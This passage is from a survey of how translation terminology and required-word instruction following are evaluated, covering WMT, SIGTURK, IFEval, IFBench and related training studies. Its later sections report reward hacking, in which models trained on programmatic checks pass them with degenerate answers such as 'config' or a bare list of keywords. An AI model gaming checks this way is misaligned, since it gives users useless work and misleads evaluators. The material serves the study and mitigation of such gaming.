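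Liao and Melero found a direct conflict between translation quality and required terms in the 2026 test. Its Polish glossary gives *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to become *zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*, which names the same thing twice. An editor would change one of them, and CometKiwi rated a version with *pokrywa bagażnika* 0.13 higher. When they used CometKiwi to guide corrections, it also tended to score edits higher when they removed required terms. Liao and Melero accepted an edit only if it raised the CometKiwi score without lowering term accuracy for the document.

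Whether using the required terms lowers quality depends on the method and the glossary. Swapping in a term after the sentence is finished often damages the sentence, because the rest of it doesn't adapt. A good language model that sees the term beforehand can build the sentence around it, usually with little or no loss of quality. Quality does drop when a glossary entry doesn't suit the text, as with the two words for the car boot, but then the glossary is at fault. A score based on the reference may hide this loss, so an evaluator looking for it should have readers compare the same system's output with and without the glossary.

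### Term accuracy as a training reward

A program can count terms in a fraction of a second, which makes term accuracy tempting as a reward for training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes translations, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several teams in WMT's 2025 test did this:

- The Barcelona Supercomputing Center rewarded two models for producing the right terms and for a high score from a quality metric. The models reached 91.3% and 93.7% on terms, with chrF++ scores of 67.3 and 66.0.
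- BIT rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, for term accuracy. It reached 97.0%, but its chrF++ was 63.7, lower than the baseline's 67.4.
- Lingua Custodia, in *Lingua Custodia’s participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), first trained a model on examples and then added a reward based on BLEU and one for using the terms. Its main system reached only 70.2%, with a chrF++ of 61.4.

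Rewarding a model for using the required terms therefore doesn't guarantee high term accuracy or good translations. The results don't show which reward is best, because the teams used different data and methods, and Lingua Custodia's models had only about 4 billion parameters.

BIT's chrF++ fits the expectation that rewarding terms alone harms translation, but it is weak evidence because the team may have submitted the wrong files for some of the dictionaries. When its system was given random words, its German and Russian output contained about 97% of the proper terms, which it should not have seen. No other system got above 60% in either language.

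The Barcelona team later dropped the reward. Its newer model was trained only on examples, including those in which the earlier model had missed a required term. On the 2025 test it beat the reward-trained model on term accuracy (94.0% against 91.3%) and chrF (69.4 against 67.3). Liao and Melero point out that the rest of the two models' training data also differed, but the result still shows that a model can do well without a reward for terms.

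Cohere trains its North Small Translate model on pairs of translations instead. A language model replaces each name in a reference translation with an equally valid alternative and leaves the rest unchanged. The glossary contains the new names, and training teaches North Small Translate to prefer the rewritten text to the original. Because the two texts differ only in equally valid names, a general preference for better writing can't explain the choice, and the model has to use the glossary.

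A term count is a poor test of a system that was trained with the same count as its reward. A reward for matching lemmas does not penalize wrong endings, and a reward that requires only one *Überdruckventil* per sentence does not penalize a mistranslation of a second "relief valve". The evaluator should test such a system with a measure it was not trained on, such as a different way of matching or a human check of 100 or 200 terms. The same applies when a system picks its output from many candidates by counting terms, as Laniqo and MeGuMa did.

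### WMT 2026

The 2026 task replaced the sentence test with documents of about 2,000 words. WMT (2026) describes two versions. In the first, a team receives a dictionary for the whole collection of documents, and again translates without a dictionary, with the proper one and with random words. In the second, the team receives sample sentences with their translations instead of a dictionary, and has to work out the terms from those and apply them to new documents. The languages include Polish and Basque, which both have many word endings.

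Term accuracy in the dictionary version was much higher than on the 2025 documents. Liao and Melero report these results for the eight submissions, out of 22, that used the most terms:

| | Term accuracy, English–Polish | Term accuracy, Spanish–Basque | Term accuracy, average | chrF++, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 75.3 |
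| COZY-flash | 94.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 74.4 |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 73.8 |
| Cozy | 93.6% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 75.6 |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 73.1 |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 73.7 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 74.6 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 74.4 |

Five of the eight systems used more of the Polish terms than the human translation did, and one tied with it. They were not necessarily better than the translator on terms, since the reference may have lost points for sensible omissions or unrecognised forms. Either way, a system that scores 97% here has not done more of what a client would want than one that scores 94%. An evaluator can use the reference's score as a rough ceiling and distrust differences between systems that score near or above it. In Basque, the reference scored 99.1%, so there is still room for real differences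 between systems.

Among these eight, only Agentic-OPUS and Cozy are on the Pareto frontier. Agentic-OPUS scores 0.7 points higher on terms, and Cozy scores 0.3 higher on chrF++. It would be hard to justify choosing one over the other on those figures alone.

The organisers' paper on the task, by Charkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2026), is subtitled *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*, according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Liao and Melero describe the same problem. The dictionary for the collection contains many entries that don't apply to a given document, so their system cuts the text into pieces of about 500 words and gives the model only the entries whose source term occurs in each piece. If the search misses an inflected source term, the model isn't given the entry. In the 2025 sentence test, every dictionary already fitted its sentence,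 so each missed term was a failure to follow the glossary.

A single term accuracy mixes these two failures. If *f* is the share of terms that the search finds, *u* the share of those that the model uses, and *d* the share of the remaining terms that it happens to get right unaided, then:

term accuracy = f × u + (1 − f) × d

Suppose a search finds 90% of the terms. The model uses 99% of the terms it receives and gets half of the missed ones right by itself, so its term accuracy is 94.1%. Perfect use of the supplied terms would raise it to 95%, while a perfect search would raise it to 99%. A developer who sees only the 94.1% might spend months training the model when improving the search would help more. Recording which entries reached the model is enough to separate search errors from model errors.

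Because words in the new languages have so many endings, the organisers also planned a separate score for whether each term is grammatical in its context. Neither term accuracy nor chrF++ can replace it, since both give little or no penalty for wrong endings.

After the official results, the organisers opened a leaderboard where teams can submit improved systems until the end of 2026. Because the organisers have already published the references, the scoring programs and every team's translations, a team can adjust its system until the score goes up. Later entries will therefore be weaker evidence of how a system would do on a new glossary.

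### The English–Turkish task

A smaller comparison in 2026 tested whether systems can adopt the terms that specialists choose. SIGTURK, a workshop on Turkic languages, ran it on the view that experts in a field should decide how its English terms are translated into their own language. The organisers collected 3,300 English–Turkish sentence pairs from scientific texts, with 10,157 pairs of terms (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*). That is about three terms per sentence, compared with one or two in WMT's 2025 sentences.

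The task has three parts. In the first, a system finds the technical terms and links them to their translations. In the second, it corrects wrong translations of terms using hints from experts. In the third, it finds the terms in a draft translation, looks them up in a glossary and corrects the text. This division gives separate scores for finding terms and for using them, unlike a single score for term accuracy.

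On the last part, a model with only 4 billion parameters that a team had trained for the purpose beat the organisers' best baseline, GPT-5.2, according to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026). Systems that looked terms up and inserted them rigidly tended to make the Turkish less fluent, much as forced terms did in Finnish. The models still had difficulty following the experts' choices and were well behind human experts. At WMT, by contrast, the best systems came within a point of the human reference on average. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since the Turkish one asks for corrections to a draft and WMT's asks for a new translation. The human standards also differ, because the Turkish experts chose the terms, while at WMT the program checked the translator's text against a list, as it did the systems' output.

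## Required words in open-ended text

Suppose a shop asks a language model for a short description of a desk lamp containing the words *aluminium*, *dimmable*, *recycled*, *spring* and *warranty*. There is no source text, so the model decides which details to mention, in what order and in what tone, and hundreds of descriptions would be fine. A good translation at least has the same meaning as the reference, but two good lamp descriptions may share only the five words, so BLEU would mostly measure how closely the model's choices matched one copywriter's.

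### Sentences from a set of concepts

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used early test of this kind. A system receives a few everyday concepts, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, and writes one sentence about an ordinary scene that uses all of them, in any inflected form. The test set has 1,497 groups of four or five concepts, each with about five human-written sentences.

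One of the human-style examples for these concepts is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". If that is the only reference, "A dog throws a frisbee and a man catches it" has a BLEU score of 36.6. "The dog jumps to catch the frisbee that a boy throws" describes a normal scene but scores 0, because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference. Using five references makes such low scores for reasonable sentences rarer, but five references can't cover every reasonable scene.

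Lin and colleagues therefore report coverage alongside the reference-based scores. Coverage is the average percentage of the given concepts that appear in the output, matched by lemma. They also use SPICE, a score for image captions that parses the sentences and compares who does what to what. Five graduate students ranked the output of six systems by how plausible the described scenes were.

| System | Coverage | BLEU | SPICE | Ranked first by the students |
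|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstLeven | 94.5% | 11.3 | 20.1 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 79.1% | 23.7 | 23.6 | 21.5% |
| BERT-Gen | 86.1% | 23.5 | 24.8 | 22.3% |
| UniLM | 89.2% | 30.7 | 27.4 | 21.0% |
| BART | 97.4% | 29.0 | 28.0 | 26.3% |
| T5-Large | 95.3% | 32.0 | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| Human sentences | 99.3% | 46.5 | 52.4 | |

ConstLeven is built to include required words. It covers almost as many concepts as T5-Large, but its BLEU score is about a third as high, and the students ranked it last for nearly half of the concept sets. According to Lin and colleagues, it tends to string frequent patterns together into a nonsensical sentence that contains all the required words. GPT-2 left out a fifth of the concepts, yet the students ranked it first about as often as they did UniLM. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between coverage and BLEU is only 0.37.

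BLEU's score for ConstLeven was right, so comparing output with references has some use here. But the human sentences, each compared with other people's sentences for the same concepts, have a BLEU score of only 46.5, so a good writer would lose more than half of the points. SPICE correlated better than BLEU with the students' ranking (0.94 against 0.78), after the researchers had weighted the ranking by coverage. That difference is small for a comparison of only six systems.

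The researchers also tried Post and Vilar's constrained search. BART's coverage fell from 97.4% to 84.8% and its BLEU score from 29.0 to 19.1. Forcing the required words into the output should have brought coverage close to 100%, and the paper doesn't explain why it fell. Like the similar Russian–English result, this is weak evidence against forcing.

### Checking words by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test that needs no reference text. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. Three of the 25 kinds of instruction concern words, requiring the response to contain certain keywords, contain a keyword a given number of times, or avoid certain words. The others cover features such as length, format and punctuation.

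Even a simple check can wrongly fail a response. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score, which checks the response as it is, and a loose one, which also checks it with the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line removed, in every combination. The response passes the loose check if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

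The loose score can also pass responses that broke an instruction. A response over its word limit may pass once the program deletes its first line, and a lamp description with a forbidden word in its headline passes once the program deletes the headline. Deleting lines can never reveal a missing required word, so for required words the only useful step is removing the asterisks.

IFEval reports the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts for which it follows every instruction. In late 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. The prompt figure, like the share of sentences with every term right, is closer to what a user experiences.

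A program also checks for required words more reliably than a language model, or at least it did in 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) had language models judge pairs of outputs. On the pairs that tested lexical constraints, GPT-4 was right 46.6% of the time, no better than chance. Judges have improved since then, but the judge in the English–Finnish study was still poor at detecting missing terms.

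The evaluator also has to choose required words that are compatible with each other and with the task's other instructions. *IFHierBench* (2026), which attaches required and forbidden words to parts of a text such as the headline, never makes the same word both required and forbidden, and never lets one be part of the other. If a test required *report* and banned *port*, a program that searches for strings of letters would fail every response. An example task in LIFT-Bench (2026) asks for a section in German that contains the word *tournament* at least three times. The normal German word is *Turnier*, so a response in good German would fail this requirement unless it inserted the English word.

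### IFBench and newer tests

By 2025, even models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. The paper's own test, IFBench, adds instructions of 58 new kinds to 300 requests from real users' conversations with chatbots. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

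Scores have risen a lot since then, but unevenly. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 77.1%, GPT-5.5 had 75.9%, and the leading Claude models had between 54.3% and 58.6%. Grok 4.3 later topped the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%. The order doesn't match general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same score on Artificial Analysis' overall index but were roughly 20 points apart on IFBench.

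IFBench says little about required words in particular. Ai2 counts plain required keywords among its easier demands, and the harder ones ask for things like a keyword in an exact position or sentences of matching length. Other tests look at words more closely:

- Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, devote a whole benchmark to detailed instructions about words, which a program checks.
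- *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports separate rates for using given keywords and for avoiding them. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed both more than 99% of the time. Mixtral-8x-7B used the required words in 94% of cases but avoided the forbidden ones in only 75%, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee the other.
- Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, introduced LIFT-Bench, which asks for a whole document and attaches its requirements, including counts of particular words, to single sections.

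Tying a required word to a section makes the check stricter, because the word doesn't count if it appears elsewhere. But section requirements seem easier for models to meet. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each section had its own requirements, but 0.71 when the prompt had no outline and a much shorter list applied to the whole text. Kimi K3 scored highest of the 17 models on the second kind of prompt, with 0.84. These scores combine word checks with a language model's judgments of content, so they don't measure how often a model used the required words.

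### Several requirements at once

If a model's failures are independent, the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as they do for several terms in one sentence. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time will meet five together 77% of the time and ten together 60% of the time. To meet all ten 95% of the time, it has to meet each one 99.5% of the time. If the failures aren't independent, a model that meets each requirement 95% of the time could meet all ten anywhere from 50% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

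The requirement a text generator follows least reliably often determines whether a response meets all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o follows single instructions to include keywords 98% of the time, to use a keyword a set number of times 96% of the time, and to avoid words 95% of the time. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 89% for all three. Adding a required number of sentences, which GPT-4o gets right only 73% of the time, lowers the estimate to 65%. If a shop also wants its lamp described in exactly four sentences, more responses may fail on the sentence count than on all the required words.

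These estimates assume that a requirement is as easy in company as alone. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this on 15 models with one to twelve requirements at a time, all checked by program. With *k* requirements, the average rate at which the models met each one was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so every added requirement cut the rate by about 8% of its value. Requirements about structure lost about twice as much of their initial rate per added requirement as those about words, which is reassuring for anyone who only needs keywords.

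Vasileva also found that within a model, failing one requirement was only weakly related to failing another, so the rate of meeting all the requirements should be close to the product of the rates for each one. The averages across models don't fit this pattern, probably because they mix strong and weak models. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. If half the models met each requirement 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the average would be 41%, but all eight would be met in 8.4% of cases, nearly all of them from the strong half. A developer should therefore multiply rates measured on the model in question, since an estimate based on averages over many models can be wrong by a factor of 70.

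In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) offer a different explanation for why long lists of instructions fail. They found that instructions conflict more as the list grows, and that the amount of conflict helps predict the drop in instruction following. The two results may be compatible, because Vasileva's program discards combinations of requirements that no text could satisfy (about 98% of them at twelve requirements). The test may therefore contain less conflict than a list that several departments of a company have added to over the years.

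A system can also check its own output and try again. Elder and colleagues revised finished responses and raised the rate at which models followed instructions by up to 7 points for two instructions and 4 points for ten. In Vasileva's tests, having the model correct itself or taking the best of five attempts allowed only one or two more requirements before the rate of meeting them all together collapsed.

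### Passing the check without meeting the request

A program that looks for the shop's five words would give these descriptions of the lamp the following results:

| Description | Words found | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The dimmable lamp has an arm of recycled aluminium, which a steel spring holds in place. Two-year warranty. | 5 of 5 | Nothing wrong |
| A beautiful lamp for any desk. Aluminium, dimmable, recycled, spring, warranty. | 5 of 5 | The words are just a list at the end |
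| Dimmable lamp in recycled aluminium with a two-year warranty. Brighten your desk this spring! | 5 of 5 | *Spring* is the season, so the mechanism is missing |
| Dimmable lamp in recycled aluminium with a steel spring. Ask our staff what "warranty" means. | 5 of 5 | The text only quotes *warranty* and promises nothing |
| Dimmable lamp with a steel spring. It contains no recycled aluminium and has no warranty. | 5 of 5 | Two of the claims are the opposite of what the shop wanted |
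| Lamp with adjustable brightness, an arm of recycled aluminium, a steel spring and a two-year warranty. | 4 of 5 | Good, but *dimmable* is missing |

The second description does in open-ended text what appending terms does in a translation. An evaluator can catch some cases by deleting the last line and checking again for the required words. This reverses the purpose of IFEval's loose check, which deletes lines to avoid false failures. It would also flag honest descriptions that mention the warranty last, so a person has to review what it finds. The wrong sense, the quotation and the denials need a human reader or a capable judge model from the start.

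Real models produce cruder versions of this. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the keywords *call*, *implement*, *physical* and *shoulder*, and at least five uses of *interview*. The model repeats the five words in bold over and over instead of working out the price. This is partly the prompt's fault, since only *implement* has anything to do with the question, and the researchers admit that some of their constraints seem contrived.

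A sensible constraint can have the same effect. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Its entire answer was "config", which passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model, had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Judge models rated that answer 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint.

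Yoon and colleagues also compared leading models on IFBench and found that those with higher scores on the checks tended to get lower quality ratings. All the models gave good answers when the request came without the constraint, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. This makes gaps between model families on the IFBench leaderboard harder to interpret. A model may be 20 points ahead because it follows instructions more closely, or because its answers lose more quality in meeting them.

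### Training on the check

A check that a program can run is also an obvious reward for training, as term accuracy is in translation. Three groups trained models with rewards from checks like those in IFEval and IFBench. The effects were similar:

| | Model | IFBench score | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | 25.5 → 44.6 | AlpacaEval 2, general answer quality: 33.5 → 21.3 |
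| Yoon and colleagues | Average of five set-ups | 27.0 → 44.9 | Quality rating out of 10: 4.5 → 3.0 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 → 43.0 | Median length of answers: 114 → 28.5 words |

In all three cases the model gained between 16 and 19 points on the checks, but its answers got worse or much shorter. When Goldstein and colleagues kept training, the median answer shrank to 18 words, and 38% of the answers scored at least 0.8 on the checks despite having fewer than 30 words. The model answered "China" when a user asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word repeated more than four times.

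The constraint itself causes some of the loss in quality. Nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without repeating a word, and the judge models rate the answer against the request alone, so they penalise a model for obeying the constraint. But this can't explain all of the loss. Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell, by 1.3 points out of 10, on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. It fell by 2.1 points on prompts that the model passed only after training.

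The evidence has two gaps for someone who mainly cares about required words. The quality ratings come from language models, and no human readers rated the writing before and after training. The rewards also covered many kinds of constraint, and Yoon and colleagues found the most damage with the hardest ones. Including five relevant keywords in a product description interferes much less with the writing than avoiding repeated words, so training on keywords alone might do less harm, but none of the three studies tested that.

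### Adding a quality rating

The simplest remedy is to reward quality as well. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For a response with check reward V and quality score S, the final reward F is:

- F = V + 1 if the response passes at least one check and S is above 7
- F = V − 0.5 if it passes at least one check and S is 7 or lower
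- F = V if it passes none

Suppose the only requirement is that the lamp description contains the five words, and passing is worth 1. A good description with all five earns 2, and the list of bare words earns 0.5. An excellent description that lacks *dimmable* earns 0, so the model still does better with the list than with that description. The added reward raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6, close to its original 33.5. But its IFBench score was only 30.0, so it kept less than a quarter of its gain on the checks.

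Goldstein and colleagues included content in the requirements. In their training data, a section might have to use a word three times and also explain how a tournament began, and a judge model decides whether it does. None of the resulting model's answers were both high-scoring and under 30 words, and the median length stayed above 380 words. The method prevented the damage, but it hardly taught the model to follow unfamiliar instructions, with a gain of only 0.8 points on IFBench.

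The result also depends on the judge, which was unreliable. The researchers compared their chosen model, Gemma-4-31B, with human labels on 305 requirements, 78 of which people had marked as not met. Gemma caught 10 of the 78 when it read the whole document and 33 when it read only the passage that the requirement applied to. An evaluator should therefore show a judge one passage and one question at a time, and still expect it to miss more than half of the failures.

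CALIF, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, needs no judge. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without. The program then calculates the probability the original model assigns to each answer, given the request without the constraint. An answer like "config" is very improbable, and the answer written without the constraint is usually more probable. During training, a response that earns a reward from the checks gets a small bonus if its probability lies between those of the two answers. If its probability is below both, it gets no bonus, and if it is above both, it gets no reward at all.

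The upper limit is there to prevent repetition. When the researchers simply rewarded probable answers, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With both limits, the average IFBench score over the five set-ups rose from 27.0 to 34.6 and the quality rating stayed about the same, at 4.6. Training on the checks alone had raised the score to 44.9, so the method gave up more than half of that gain to protect the quality of the writing.

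An evaluator comparing finished systems doesn't need a single reward and can separately report the share of texts that contain all the required words, which a program counts, and the share that a reader finds acceptable as an answer to the request. These two shares don't show how many texts meet both conditions. If 90 of 100 lamp descriptions contain all five words and 85 are acceptable, the number that meet both conditions could be from 75 to 85. The shop can use only the descriptions that meet both, so the evaluator should count those directly.
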